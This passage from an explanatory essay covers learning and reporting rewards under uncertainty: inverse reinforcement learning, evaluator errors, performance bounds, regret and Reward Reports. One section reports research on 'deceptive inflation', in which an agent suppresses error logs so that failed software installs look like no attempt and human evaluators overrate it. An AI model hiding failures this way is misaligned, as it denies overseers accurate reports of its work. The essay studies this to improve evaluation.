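Here Q(s, a) is the highest expected return attainable after taking action a in state s, and β sets how consistently the person picks the better action. If c is 5, the robots' returns are 9, 7 and 6, and a company that chooses in this way with β = 1 sends out A on 84 per cent of days, B on 11 per cent and C on 4 per cent. The logarithm of the ratio between two of these frequencies equals the difference in return, so an observer can now tell from the company's mistakes that B is better than C. In general, if this model is right and the data are unlimited, behaviour determines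 the reward up to changes that preserve the policy ordering. An imperfect demonstrator can therefore reveal the whole ordering, which a perfect one usually cannot.

People can also compare two runs and say which they prefer. Researchers usually model their answers with the same kind of noise:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)]))

With β = 1, if people prefer one run to another 73 per cent of the time, its return is higher by 1. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier theorem that if people see both runs completely and choose according to the formula, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible run up to a single additive constant. Several reward functions may produce these returns, but they all rank policies the same way.

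### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

These favourable results assume that the behavioural model is correct, but no simple model of human behaviour is fully correct. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, although much behavioural research suggests otherwise. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* examines how far such mistakes can distort the inferred reward. It uses a distance between rewards that is 0 if they order all policies identically and 1 if they order them in opposite ways.

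A wrong discount factor alone can cause a large error. With γ = 0.9, the discounted terms of the parcel bonus from the earlier example (1.8 for picking up a parcel, −0.2 for the next step and −2 for handing it over) sum to zero over a trip, even if every term is multiplied by 1,000. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.9 can't determine from behaviour whether the person's reward contains such a bonus. Suppose the person really discounts at 0.99, and engineers then train a robot at 0.99 on an inferred reward that includes the bonus at 1,000 times its original size. The discounted terms for a three-step trip then add up to about −358, so the robot may not carry parcels at all.

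If the two discount factors are closer together, less of the bonus is left over, but a larger bonus makes up for this. Any difference between the discount factors, however small, therefore makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the two standardised rewards. The same holds if the algorithm is slightly wrong about the probabilities of next states, such as how often a crossing ends in a collision.

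Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a company sends out robot A on 50.1 per cent of days and robot B on 49.9 per cent. Someone who watches for a year could easily see B more often and wrongly infer that the company prefers it. No continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann one, rules out large errors of this kind. If the company is nearly indifferent between the robots, the mistake matters little. But the company may instead choose almost evenly because it is careless, and then the difference between the robots could matter a great deal. The frequencies alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

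A wrong value of β, by contrast, is harmless to the ranking. It multiplies all the inferred differences in return by the same number.

These theorems describe the worst case because they allow the inferred reward to be anything, including a reward with an implausible bonus in the thousands. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of these problems, provided the set still contains the intended reward. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in practice, but that more accurate models reduce them. Cao and colleagues showed in the same year that observing a person in several environments narrows the range of possible rewards.

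It is much harder to learn the behavioural model and the reward from the same data. A company that always sends out A may be choosing the best robot under one reward or the worst under the opposite reward. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring the simplest combined explanation does not solve this problem.

### The written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also human behaviour, so it can serve as evidence about the intended reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Those rewards may be wrong in other environments.

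In their model, the return of a run is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses. Let w be the weights of a possible intended reward. Let φ be the average feature totals that an agent collects if it optimises the written reward in the designer's environment. The probability that a designer with intended weights w writes this reward is

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ)

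The product w·φ is the intended return of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and β now measures how good the designer is at her job. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of the weights, before anyone has seen the written reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. It is needed because some weights give every behaviour a high return, and so don't explain why she wrote this reward rather than another.

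Suppose a robot can reach its target over six cells of dirt or four cells of grass. Each cell of dirt costs 1, and each cell of grass costs either 1 or 2, which seem equally likely in advance. The designer chose between two rewards, one that leads the robot over dirt and one that leads it over grass, and wrote the first. With β = 1, she would choose that reward with probability 0.12 if grass costs 1 and 0.88 if it costs 2. The probability that grass costs 2 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

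Now suppose that the intended reward for each lava cell is either 0 or −100, again with equal probability, and that the designer's map contains no lava. The robot crosses no lava whatever reward she writes. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in both w·φ and Z(w), and the two possible weights each keep a probability of 50 per cent. Even if the written reward gives lava a weight of exactly zero, that is no evidence that lava is harmless.

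Not knowing the intended reward for lava makes no difference on the designer's map, because no route there crosses lava. On a new map, the intended return of a route with one cell of lava is either the written return or 100 lower, which gives a standard deviation of 50. With two cells, the standard deviation is 100. Uncertainty about the return grows as the agent encounters more things that the designer never had to consider. The same reasoning applies to features that always occur together on the designer's map but not elsewhere. If two sensors always agree there about where the target is, a reward that relies on the first is no more likely to be the intended one than a reward that relies on the second.

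Z(w) can rarely be calculated exactly, because that requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z(w), either by sampling rewards or by treating the written reward as a set of demonstrations in the original environment. The agent then chooses routes that do well under the worst of a sample of plausible rewards. In gridworlds where lava appeared only after the design stage and covered 5 per cent of the cells, such agents entered lava less often than agents that took the written reward literally. The method worked even when the agent had no lava sensor and received only 50 raw measurements per cell. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as target.

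Because the agent is cautious, it avoids even unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also fails if the set of candidate rewards contains nothing close to the intended one.

Many practitioners working on the Hungry Thirsty environment wrote rewards that were wrong in that same environment, which is a further reason for doubt. If a written reward mistakenly keeps the agent at the water, inverse reward design treats this as evidence that its author wanted the agent there.

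### Evaluators who see only part of a run

A person's answers can also be misleading because she did not see everything. Lang and colleagues study people who compare runs they have only partly observed. In their main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation looks the same as no attempt.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, no attempt 0, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −6, and that half of all attempts succeed. Installing openly has an expected return of 0.5, and installing with errors suppressed has −0.5. But when the log is blank, the evaluator thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that it hides a failure, so she values a blank log at −0.6. A reward fitted to her comparisons therefore gives open installation 0.5 and suppressed installation 2.2, which ranks them in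 the wrong order. The ranking would be correct only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent's policy looks better because it makes people overestimate its results. In the opposite problem, overjustification, the agent gives up some true return to avoid being underestimated. For example, if evaluators doubt that a silent installation succeeded, an agent may learn to produce long logs that the evaluators would rather not read. When the observations are a fixed function of what happened, a policy that maximizes the return evaluators perceive but not the true return must show at least one of these faults relative to a policy that maximizes the true return but not the perceived return.

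Collecting more comparisons does not help, since the evaluator makes the same mistake each time, but modelling what she sees and believes can. In four test cases, ordinary reward learning never found the best policy, whereas a version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck according to the researchers. Even then, some ambiguity may remain. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparisons determine only the average value of the two cases, and a reward that strongly favours suppression fits the data as well as the intended one. If no such ambiguity exists, small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. This guarantee is much better than those available for learning from demonstrations with a wrong discount factor.

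### Evaluators who look ahead

Someone who watches a short clip may prefer it because it ends in a promising position. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* models such a person as judging a clip by the sum of its rewards plus the value of its final state, meaning the reward she expects to follow. Standard reward learning assumes that she counts only the rewards in the clip. If she compares single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward for each state equals that state's value plus a constant, instead of the reward for being in that state.

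A three-state example shows the damage. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0, where each attempt to leave succeeds with probability 1/15. It then reaches an intermediate state with reward −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal, which has reward 20 and returns it to the common state. The best policy always moves on and earns about 1.1 per step. Relative to the common state, the intermediate state has a value of about 16.8 and the goal about 18.9. If these values are used as rewards, staying in the intermediate state earns 16.8 per step, while repeating the cycle earns only about 2.1. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state, and its intended return is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Mixing the values into the reward with a weight of about 13 per cent is enough to produce this result.

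In this example, the goal is hard to revisit, while the promising state is easy to occupy and gives low reward. Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung of a ladder it was supposed to climb on the way to a key. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper acknowledges that its exact definition of the error is probably too narrow for real tasks. Evaluators could still easily make this mistake, since the question "Which clip is better?" does not specify whether to count what might happen next.

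### Does an intended reward exist?

All of these methods assume that an intended reward exists. This is true if the owner wants the agent to follow one particular deterministic policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for each action that agrees with the policy and −1 for any other action is sufficient.

People often want something less specific than a reward function. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of runs. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no reward on states, actions and next states can express.

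Suppose a robot crosses two corridors, and its owner wants it to keep to the same side in both but doesn't mind which. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for left and right in the first corridor, and l₂ and r₂ those in the second. The acceptable policies earn l₁ + l₂ and r₁ + r₂, and the unacceptable ones earn l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + l₂. Each pair of returns adds up to the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both rank above the unacceptable ones. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a similar example, "always go in the same direction", and notes that no Markovian reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

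The robot's owner can solve the problem by adding to the state a record of which side the robot took in the first corridor. Other tasks become expressible if she doesn't require all acceptable policies to tie. If she wants at least one of two doors locked and doesn't care which, the three acceptable policies should tie. But if locking both doors is worth as much as locking either one, each lock must be worth nothing, so leaving both open ties as well. If she lets the acceptable policies differ in value, a reward of 1 per locked door ranks all three above the bad one. She could also use several reward functions. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that together they can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

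Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give exact conditions under which a reward can represent a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. For each axiom, the table gives an invented goal that violates it.

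| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, a preference or indifference | A regulator has no view on how to trade cyclists' safety against passengers' time |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A buyer prefers robot A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third option at the same odds leaves the preference unchanged | Serving either of two customers first is equally good, but tossing a coin is better because it is fair |
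| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B | A company accepts no risk of a death, however small, for a faster delivery |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference by a factor between 0 and 1 | A robot should keep to the same side in both corridors |

The first four axioms are the classical ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility for each complete history. One could then reward the agent at every step with the change in utility, but computing this may require the whole history. The fifth axiom removes that need. Several of the goals in the table aren't foolish, so someone whose goal has no reward function isn't necessarily confused about what they want.

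People can also be wrong about how the world works. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The user wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches, so any reward she would accept leads the agent to press the wrong one.

This conflict depends on what the reward may refer to. In the example, the agent cannot act in the end states, so the reward seems to apply only to pressing the switches. If it could apply to arriving in the safe state, one reward would satisfy the user and produce the right behaviour. The theorem based on the example therefore shows that such conflicts can occur, but not that they are common. However, people often reward steps they believe will lead to a goal, as nearly all the participants in Hungry Thirsty did, and such rewards fail when the belief is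 false.

Mechergui and Sreedharan propose looking instead for the user's expectations about which states the agent should visit or avoid. Their algorithm finds the expectations consistent with the written reward and the user's beliefs, then asks her about those that conflict in the real environment. In gridworlds of up to 144 cells, it needed 1.4 to about 14 questions on average. A modified version of inverse reward design violated about one to six expectations, but it omitted the original method's probability calculations, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original. The algorithm must also be given the user's mistaken beliefs in advance.

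### When a partial ranking is enough

An evaluator often doesn't need a complete reward function. The company that always sent out A revealed only that c lies between 2.5 and 20, but that is enough to rank A above both B and C, which is all a buyer needs to know to choose the best of the three.

Such partial rankings can be formalized. Abel and colleagues allow a task to leave some policies unranked, and Bowling and colleagues note that the classical axioms have versions without completeness. An ordinary reward function, however, can't leave anything unranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that designers who use one are therefore limited to goals without incomparable outcomes.

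It matters why two agents are unranked. If the company has a definite view on collisions that the evaluator hasn't discovered, asking it to compare B and C would settle the order. If it has never formed a view, it may give an answer only because someone asked, and a different question might have produced the opposite answer.

A partial ranking also depends on which rewards the evaluator considers possible. If the set includes a constant reward, no agent is strictly better than another under every candidate. If the set is too narrow, every candidate can give the same wrong ranking. Suppose the company sent out A every day only because B was being repaired, and the intended penalty for a collision is 1. A ranks first under every candidate penalty between 2.5 and 20, but the company would have preferred B.

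## How should performance be reported when several rewards remain possible?

Suppose the delivery company is unsure how heavily to penalize a collision. It assigns a probability of 0.75 to a penalty of 1 and 0.25 to a penalty of 9, with a delivery worth 1 in both cases. Robot A averages 10 deliveries and 0.2 collisions a day, and robot B averages 12 deliveries and 1.0 collisions.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
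|---|---|---|
| Return at a penalty of 1 | 9.8 | 11 |
| Return at a penalty of 9 | 8.2 | 3 |
| Mean return | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| Probability of being the better robot | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Worst return | 8.2 | 3 |
| Largest regret | 1.2 | 5.2 |

Regret here is the return lost by using one robot when the other would have earned more under the same reward. A has the higher mean, the better worst case and the smaller maximum regret. B is three times as likely to earn the higher return, but its margin would be much smaller than A's if A won.

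A report that gives only the two means contains no trace of this. As *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) emphasises, return is linear in the reward function, so the mean return over several rewards equals the return under the mean reward:

mean of J(π) = Σ (mean of R(s, a)) × F(s, a)

The mean penalty is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3, which gives the robots returns of 9.4 and 9.0. A company certain that the penalty was 3 would publish the same two numbers.

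Uncertainty about the reward does not always threaten a comparison. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) considers rules for assigning treatments when the recorded reward may overstate the true one by up to a known amount. Subtracting that amount gives a lower bound on each rule's true value, and the ranking changes only if the average subtraction differs between rules. If the company were unsure only about the cost of a daily inspection that both robots need, a change in that cost would shift both returns by the same amount. In contrast, moving from the mild collision penalty to the severe one lowers A's return by 1.6 and B's by 8.

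### The unit of reward

The means also depend on the choice of unit. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, so evidence about rankings cannot determine the factor. If the company multiplies the second hypothesis by 0.1, a delivery adds 0.1 and a collision subtracts 0.9. The returns under that hypothesis become 0.82 for A and 0.3 for B, and the means become about 7.6 and 8.3. B now has the higher mean, as it would with any factor below about 0.69.

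*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same problem for an agent that divides its belief between ethical theories. If one theory measures value in "utils" and the other in "micro-utils", a weighted average gives the second too much influence. According to the paper, theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology may have no common scale. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to combining several people's reward functions by maximising a measure of social welfare, since rescaling one of the functions can change the result.

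The usual remedy is to normalise, which means rescaling every candidate reward by a common rule before averaging, but the choice of rule can determine the result. The last row of the table includes robot C, which makes 6 deliveries a day with no collisions.

| Rule | Mean for A | Mean for B | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery is worth 1 | 9.40 | 9.00 | Deliveries matter equally under both hypotheses |
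| A collision costs 1 | 7.58 | 8.33 | Collisions matter equally under both |
| The sizes of the weights add up to 1 | 3.88 | 4.20 | Deliveries and collisions together matter equally under both |
| The best robot scores 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | The best robot is equally valuable under both |
| The best robot scores 1 and the worst 0 | 0.82 | 0.75 | The gap between best and worst matters equally under both |

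*MORAL* (2022), a method that learns from several experts, uses a version of the fourth rule. It divides each learned reward by the return of a policy trained on that reward, partly so that one person's answer cannot rule out too many possible weights. The fourth rule is sensitive to added constants. If shaping adds 100 to both robots' returns under the severe penalty, their scores there become 1 and 0.95, and B has the higher mean. Constants cancel under the fifth rule, but the result depends on which robots are compared. Without C, the means are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B.

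No rule is right for every case, and the reason for choosing one has to come from outside the reward functions. If the delivery company knows what it earns from a delivery and is unsure only about collisions, it has a reason to choose the first rule, under which A leads.

Other summaries share this weakness. With the second hypothesis multiplied by 0.1, the largest regrets are 1.2 for A and 0.52 for B, so regret now favours B too. Worst returns also depend on added constants. If the company adds 20 to every return under the severe penalty, the worst returns are 9.8 for A and 11 for B, although the ranking under each penalty is unchanged. Added constants do not affect regrets or differences in mean return, because they cancel when one return is subtracted from another. The probability of being the better robot depends on neither the unit nor the constant, but it does not measure how large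 the difference in return is.

### Lower bounds on performance

If the company has a distribution over rewards, it can report a figure that a robot's performance will probably reach. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed such a bound for agents that learn from demonstrations. They draw many reward functions from the posterior, the distribution over rewards given what the demonstrator did. For each one, they compute the policy's loss, which is the best attainable return minus the policy's own. They then sort the losses and report one slightly above the 95th percentile, to be 95 per cent confident that the limited sample has not made the bound too low. With 1,000 samples, they would report the 961st smallest loss rather than the 950th. They fix the scale of the losses by requiring the absolute values of the reward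 weights to add up to 1.

Their driving experiment shows why a percentile can be better than the worst case. They gave the method one 100-step demonstration in which a car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. They then used it to rank three policies: one that avoided all collisions but preferred the right-hand lane, one that stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them.

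| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | 95th-percentile bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because it is computed under the most damaging reward possible, which puts all its weight on whichever feature differs most in frequency between the policy and the demonstration. For the safe policy, that feature is the lane. But the demonstrator changed lanes at random and steered round every car, which someone who cared only about lanes would be very unlikely to do. Such a reward therefore has very low posterior probability, and the percentile bound ranks all three policies correctly.

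Brown and Niekum suggest that a robot could ask for more demonstrations until the bound is low enough, and *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) pursues this idea. The bound needs little data. On random gridworlds, an older kind of guarantee would have required 23,146 demonstrations to match the bound that Brown and Niekum obtained from one. But their bound depends on a parameter that sets how much to trust the demonstrator. When the demonstrator chose at random on 20 per cent of steps, settings from just above 1 up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but at 50 the method treated mistakes as preferences and often understated the loss. The method is also slow, because it must solve a planning problem for every reward it samples.

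A percentile does not depend on how low the returns beyond it are. If the severe penalty had a probability of 0.04, the 5th percentiles of the robots' returns would be 9.8 for A and 11 for B, even if that penalty were 9,000. Where rare disasters matter, the average of the worst 5 per cent of returns is more informative. With a severe penalty of 9, that average would be about 8.5 for A and 4.6 for B. Brown and Niekum note that their framework allows this measure, which is known in finance as conditional value at risk.

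### Agents that do nothing

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, made such bounds fast enough to compute for Atari games. Their method, Bayesian REX, starts from 12 ranked demonstrations of a game, which give 66 pairwise preferences. A neural network converts the screen images into 64 features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. An agent's expected return is therefore the same weighted sum of the features' expected totals over a run. The researchers estimate these totals once for each agent, from 100 runs, then multiply them by each sampled set of weights to get the agent's return under that reward. Drawing 100,000 rewards took about five minutes on a laptop, whereas a single sample by the older method would have taken more than ten hours of training.

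They tested the bounds on agents saved at four stages of training, on agents trained on a learned reward, and on an agent that never does anything. The bound is the 5th percentile of return over the posterior. (Predicted returns from different games are not comparable.)

| Game | Agent | Mean predicted return | Lower bound | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Last of the four stages | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
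| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Last of the four stages | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Last of the four stages | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle agent survives until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps. Better demonstrations tended to last longer, so a learned reward may include a small bonus for every step, which adds up to a high mean over such a long run. However, some plausible rewards penalise idleness, so the agent's poor performance is visible in the lower bound.

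The same bound was too conservative in Breakout, where it put the best player far below every other agent, including the idle one. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the evidence did not rule out that hitting the upper bricks is bad. A low bound can therefore mean that a policy is bad or only that it is unlike anything the person has ranked. In Seaquest the bound was not conservative enough, and the idle agent came out far ahead of agents that played.

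Adding one or two ranked runs to the demonstrations corrected both errors. When Brown and colleagues added one run of the idle Seaquest agent, ranked below the other demonstrations, the agent's bound fell to −578.2. In Breakout, they added one run from the best player and one from the idle agent, and the bounds changed to 289.1 for the best player and −13.5 for the idle agent. Both corrections required someone to first suspect the idle agent and rank its behaviour.

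Training against a learned reward can also inflate the bound. In another Beam Rider test, Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of two agents. The agent trained on the learned reward had a higher bound than the one trained on the real score (38.1 against 19.5) but a lower game score (649 against 2,135). This looks like the selection effect again, since training favoured behaviour that scores highly under the learned reward, and many of the other sampled rewards probably share its errors.

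Run length distorted the method's results even with human players. In Space Invaders, a person who hid behind a barrier and never fired had a bound of 39.0, while one who stood still and shot scored 210 points but had a bound of only 18.6. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each run, the three highest-scoring runs had the three highest averages and the three highest bounds, although the second and third were in the wrong order. Evaluators can use the same check when surviving longer is not part of the task.

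### Regret over a set of rewards

Probabilities over rewards are often hard to justify. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, do without them and assume only a set of possible rewards, such as an upper and a lower limit for each number. The largest regret of a policy over the set is

max over R of [J*(R) − J(π, R)]

where J*(R) is the best return attainable under R. If this is 1.2, no other policy can beat π by more than 1.2, whichever reward in the set is the intended one. The minimax-regret policy is the one for which this figure is smallest. If the company may alternate between A and B, the best choice is to send out B on about 19 per cent of days, which lowers the largest regret from 1.2 to about 0.98.

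Regan and Boutilier prefer regret to the worst return because the worst return leads to overly conservative choices. Suppose a third penalty, 30, is also possible. The worst returns are then 4 for A and 6 for C, the robot that makes 6 deliveries, so a company that looked only at worst cases would buy C. But A's return is never more than 2 below that of the best of the three robots, while C's is 5 below if the penalty is 1. The worst-case comparison depends entirely on the penalty of 30, under which C is only slightly better.

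Regret has its own drawback, since it depends on which policies are available. We can add a fast robot to the earlier example with penalties of 1 and 9. It makes 22.5 deliveries a day with 2.5 collisions, so its return is 20 under the mild penalty and 0 under the severe one. The largest regret rises to 10.2 for A and 9 for B, so B now ranks above A, although neither policy has changed. A report of regret should therefore name the policies that were compared.

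The largest regret is easy to calculate for a short list of agents and a few uncertain weights. Because returns are linear in the reward, it occurs at a corner of the set, where each weight is at one of its limits. Ten uncertain weights give 1,024 corners to check. Finding the largest regret against all possible policies is much harder, and Regan and Boutilier could do it exactly only for small problems. They also tested a faster approximation, with an average error well under 10 per cent. Any error understates the largest regret, so the approximation does not guarantee an upper limit.

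The method also identifies which questions are worth asking. In Regan and Boutilier's program, a user answers whether the reward for one action in one state is above some value, and each answer halves the range of possible values for that reward. The program focuses on actions that matter to the current policy or to the policy that would beat it by the most. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, with about 68 per cent of the original uncertainty, measured by the total length of the ranges, still remaining. In the delivery example, where any penalty from 1 to 9 is possible, it is enough to ask whether a collision is worse than 2.5 lost deliveries. If it is, A is the best of the three robots, even though the penalty may still be anything between 2.5 and 9.

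### Separate objectives and ranges of weights

A company could also publish both the deliveries and the collisions and let readers weigh them. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning similarly give agents a separate reward for each objective and look for a set of policies instead of a single best one. A policy belongs to the Pareto set if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A, B and C all belong to it. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) describes a related idea, the coverage set, which contains at least one optimal policy for every utility function a user might have.

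This avoids false precision, but it may leave the reader with almost no ranking. As the number of objectives grows, each agent is more likely to be best at something. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) therefore treats the function that combines the objectives as part of the problem definition. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that agents can be evaluated by users' utility only if someone can write down the utility function in advance.

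Researchers still often condense their results into one number. A common choice is hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that an agent's policies dominate, measured from a reference point. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) lists several problems with hypervolume, and *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it is sensitive to the reference point. With the reference point at no deliveries and 2 collisions, A's region has an area of 10 × 1.8 = 18 and B's has 12 × 1 = 12. Moving the reference point to 6 collisions changes the areas to 58 and 60, which puts B ahead.

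The second of these papers also reports expected utility, the mean return over a distribution of weights when the agent may use a different policy for each weight. For a company that owns both robots and will learn the penalty before choosing between them, this is 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 8.2 = 10.3, compared with 9.4 for always using A. Learning the penalty is therefore worth up to 0.9 a day. But expected utility is still an average over rewards, so the rewards must be in a common unit.

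Evaluators can report the range of weights over which each agent performs best without choosing a distribution over the weights or a common unit. Of the three robots, B is best if avoiding a collision is worth less than 2.5 deliveries, A is best between 2.5 and 20, and C is best above 20. A buyer who thinks avoiding a collision is worth about ten deliveries can see that A is best. Evaluators can also show sampling error by giving each boundary as an interval.

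If the researchers recorded how often each relevant event occurred, they can compute such ranges without new runs. Otherwise they must collect data suited to all the rewards, a problem that *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (2025) studies. With more than two or three weights, the ranges become regions that are hard to describe, and changing one weight at a time can miss a reversal in the ranking. Suppose the company starts with a reward of 1 for a delivery and a penalty of 1 for a collision, and each may be wrong by 0.5. B stays ahead if only one of these figures changes by that much, but if the reward is 0.5 and the penalty is 1.5, A is ahead by 0.2.

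Recent benchmarks have begun to include small-scale checks of this sort. *GRACE-DS* (2026), an environment for data-science agents, swapped the weights it gives to performance and to code. The end-to-end score changed by 0.005, with an interval from −0.039 to 0.049. The rank correlation between reward for intermediate steps and end-to-end score was 0.176 before the swap and 0.134 after it, which still supports the conclusion that intermediate reward is no substitute for the end-to-end score. Because the swap tests only one alternative, *GRACE-DS* rightly does not claim that rankings stay the same under all weights.

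*WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate a robot's surroundings, compared success rates after training with three different learned rewards. For seven such models, the rank correlation between reward designs reached 0.957. The paper cautions that a correlation does not show that the rankings are identical or rule out an error common to all the rewards. This caution is justified, because swapping only the top two of seven agents still gives a rank correlation of 0.96, and that swap matters most to someone choosing the best agent.

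### When the intended reward is not in the set

All these methods can fail if the intended reward is not among the candidates. No penalty between 1 and 9 accounts for how often a robot blocks the pavement for people in wheelchairs. If A does this far more often than B, A's mean, lower bound and largest regret are all too favourable, and adding more candidate penalties does not correct them.

The posterior over rewards can even move away from the true reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a robot that is wrong about which options a person had. In one example, all of the person's options were poor, and she chose the route with slightly less lava. The robot assumed a different set of options, in which her route was the worst, so it took her choice as evidence against her true reward. A performance bound computed from such a posterior may be wrong even if it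 is precise.

Small errors in the model of a person can in theory badly distort the inferred reward, but the effect may usually be milder. The proof in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) relies on a contrived construction, and in the paper's experiments better models consistently gave smaller errors in the inferred reward. This is a reason to improve the model, but it does not help with an attribute that nobody has thought of.

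The ordinary practice of reporting a single return assumes a set of one reward. A bound or range over a larger set that includes that reward is less likely to leave out the intended one. But it also looks more thorough, and may mislead readers into thinking that the evaluator has considered every possibility.

An evaluator can limit this danger by stating how large an omitted effect would have to be to change the result. Suppose A leads B by 0.4 a day in mean return. If A blocks the pavement twice a day more than B, a penalty above 0.2 per blockage would put B ahead. A reader who knows more than the company about how blocked pavements affect wheelchair users can then judge whether the penalty should be that large.

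### Reward Reports

Readers can challenge the candidate rewards, the unit and the omissions only if these are written down. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) proposed a standard document for this purpose in the public policy white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. They argued that many risks of reinforcement learning arise when designers specify the task, before the system has any behaviour to inspect. They wanted the documents to be part of external oversight in safety-critical fields. The intended readers include trade regulators, standards bodies and civil society organisations.

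*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) provides a template with six sections: system details, optimisation intent, institutional interface, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Several of its questions concern uncertain rewards. Designers using the template list the measures included in the reward and those they monitor but left out, and explain why. They describe known cases of reward hacking in the field. If the reward combines several terms, they state how they chose the scaling. Where possible, they compare the behaviour that other specifications would have produced. They also state how far the tests support conclusions about the system in use.

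A Reward Report differs from a one-off description of a model because it includes a changelog. Designers set dates for revising the report and name events that would trigger an earlier revision, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold. They then record what changed and why. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) therefore presents Reward Reports as a way to keep assessing a system after its release. The worked examples cover Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project. They show that designers can answer the report's questions for very different systems, but they do not show that the answers lead to better decisions.

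The template has no question about the range of weights over which a ranking holds, but a developer could give that range when answering the questions about scaling and alternative specifications. The delivery company's entry might read: "We value a delivery at 1 because we know what it earns. We are unsure whether the penalty for a collision should be 1 or 9. Robot A is better than Robot B if the penalty is above 2.5. We have not counted blocked pavements." A wheelchair user's complaint about blocked pavements would then be a good reason to revise the entry.

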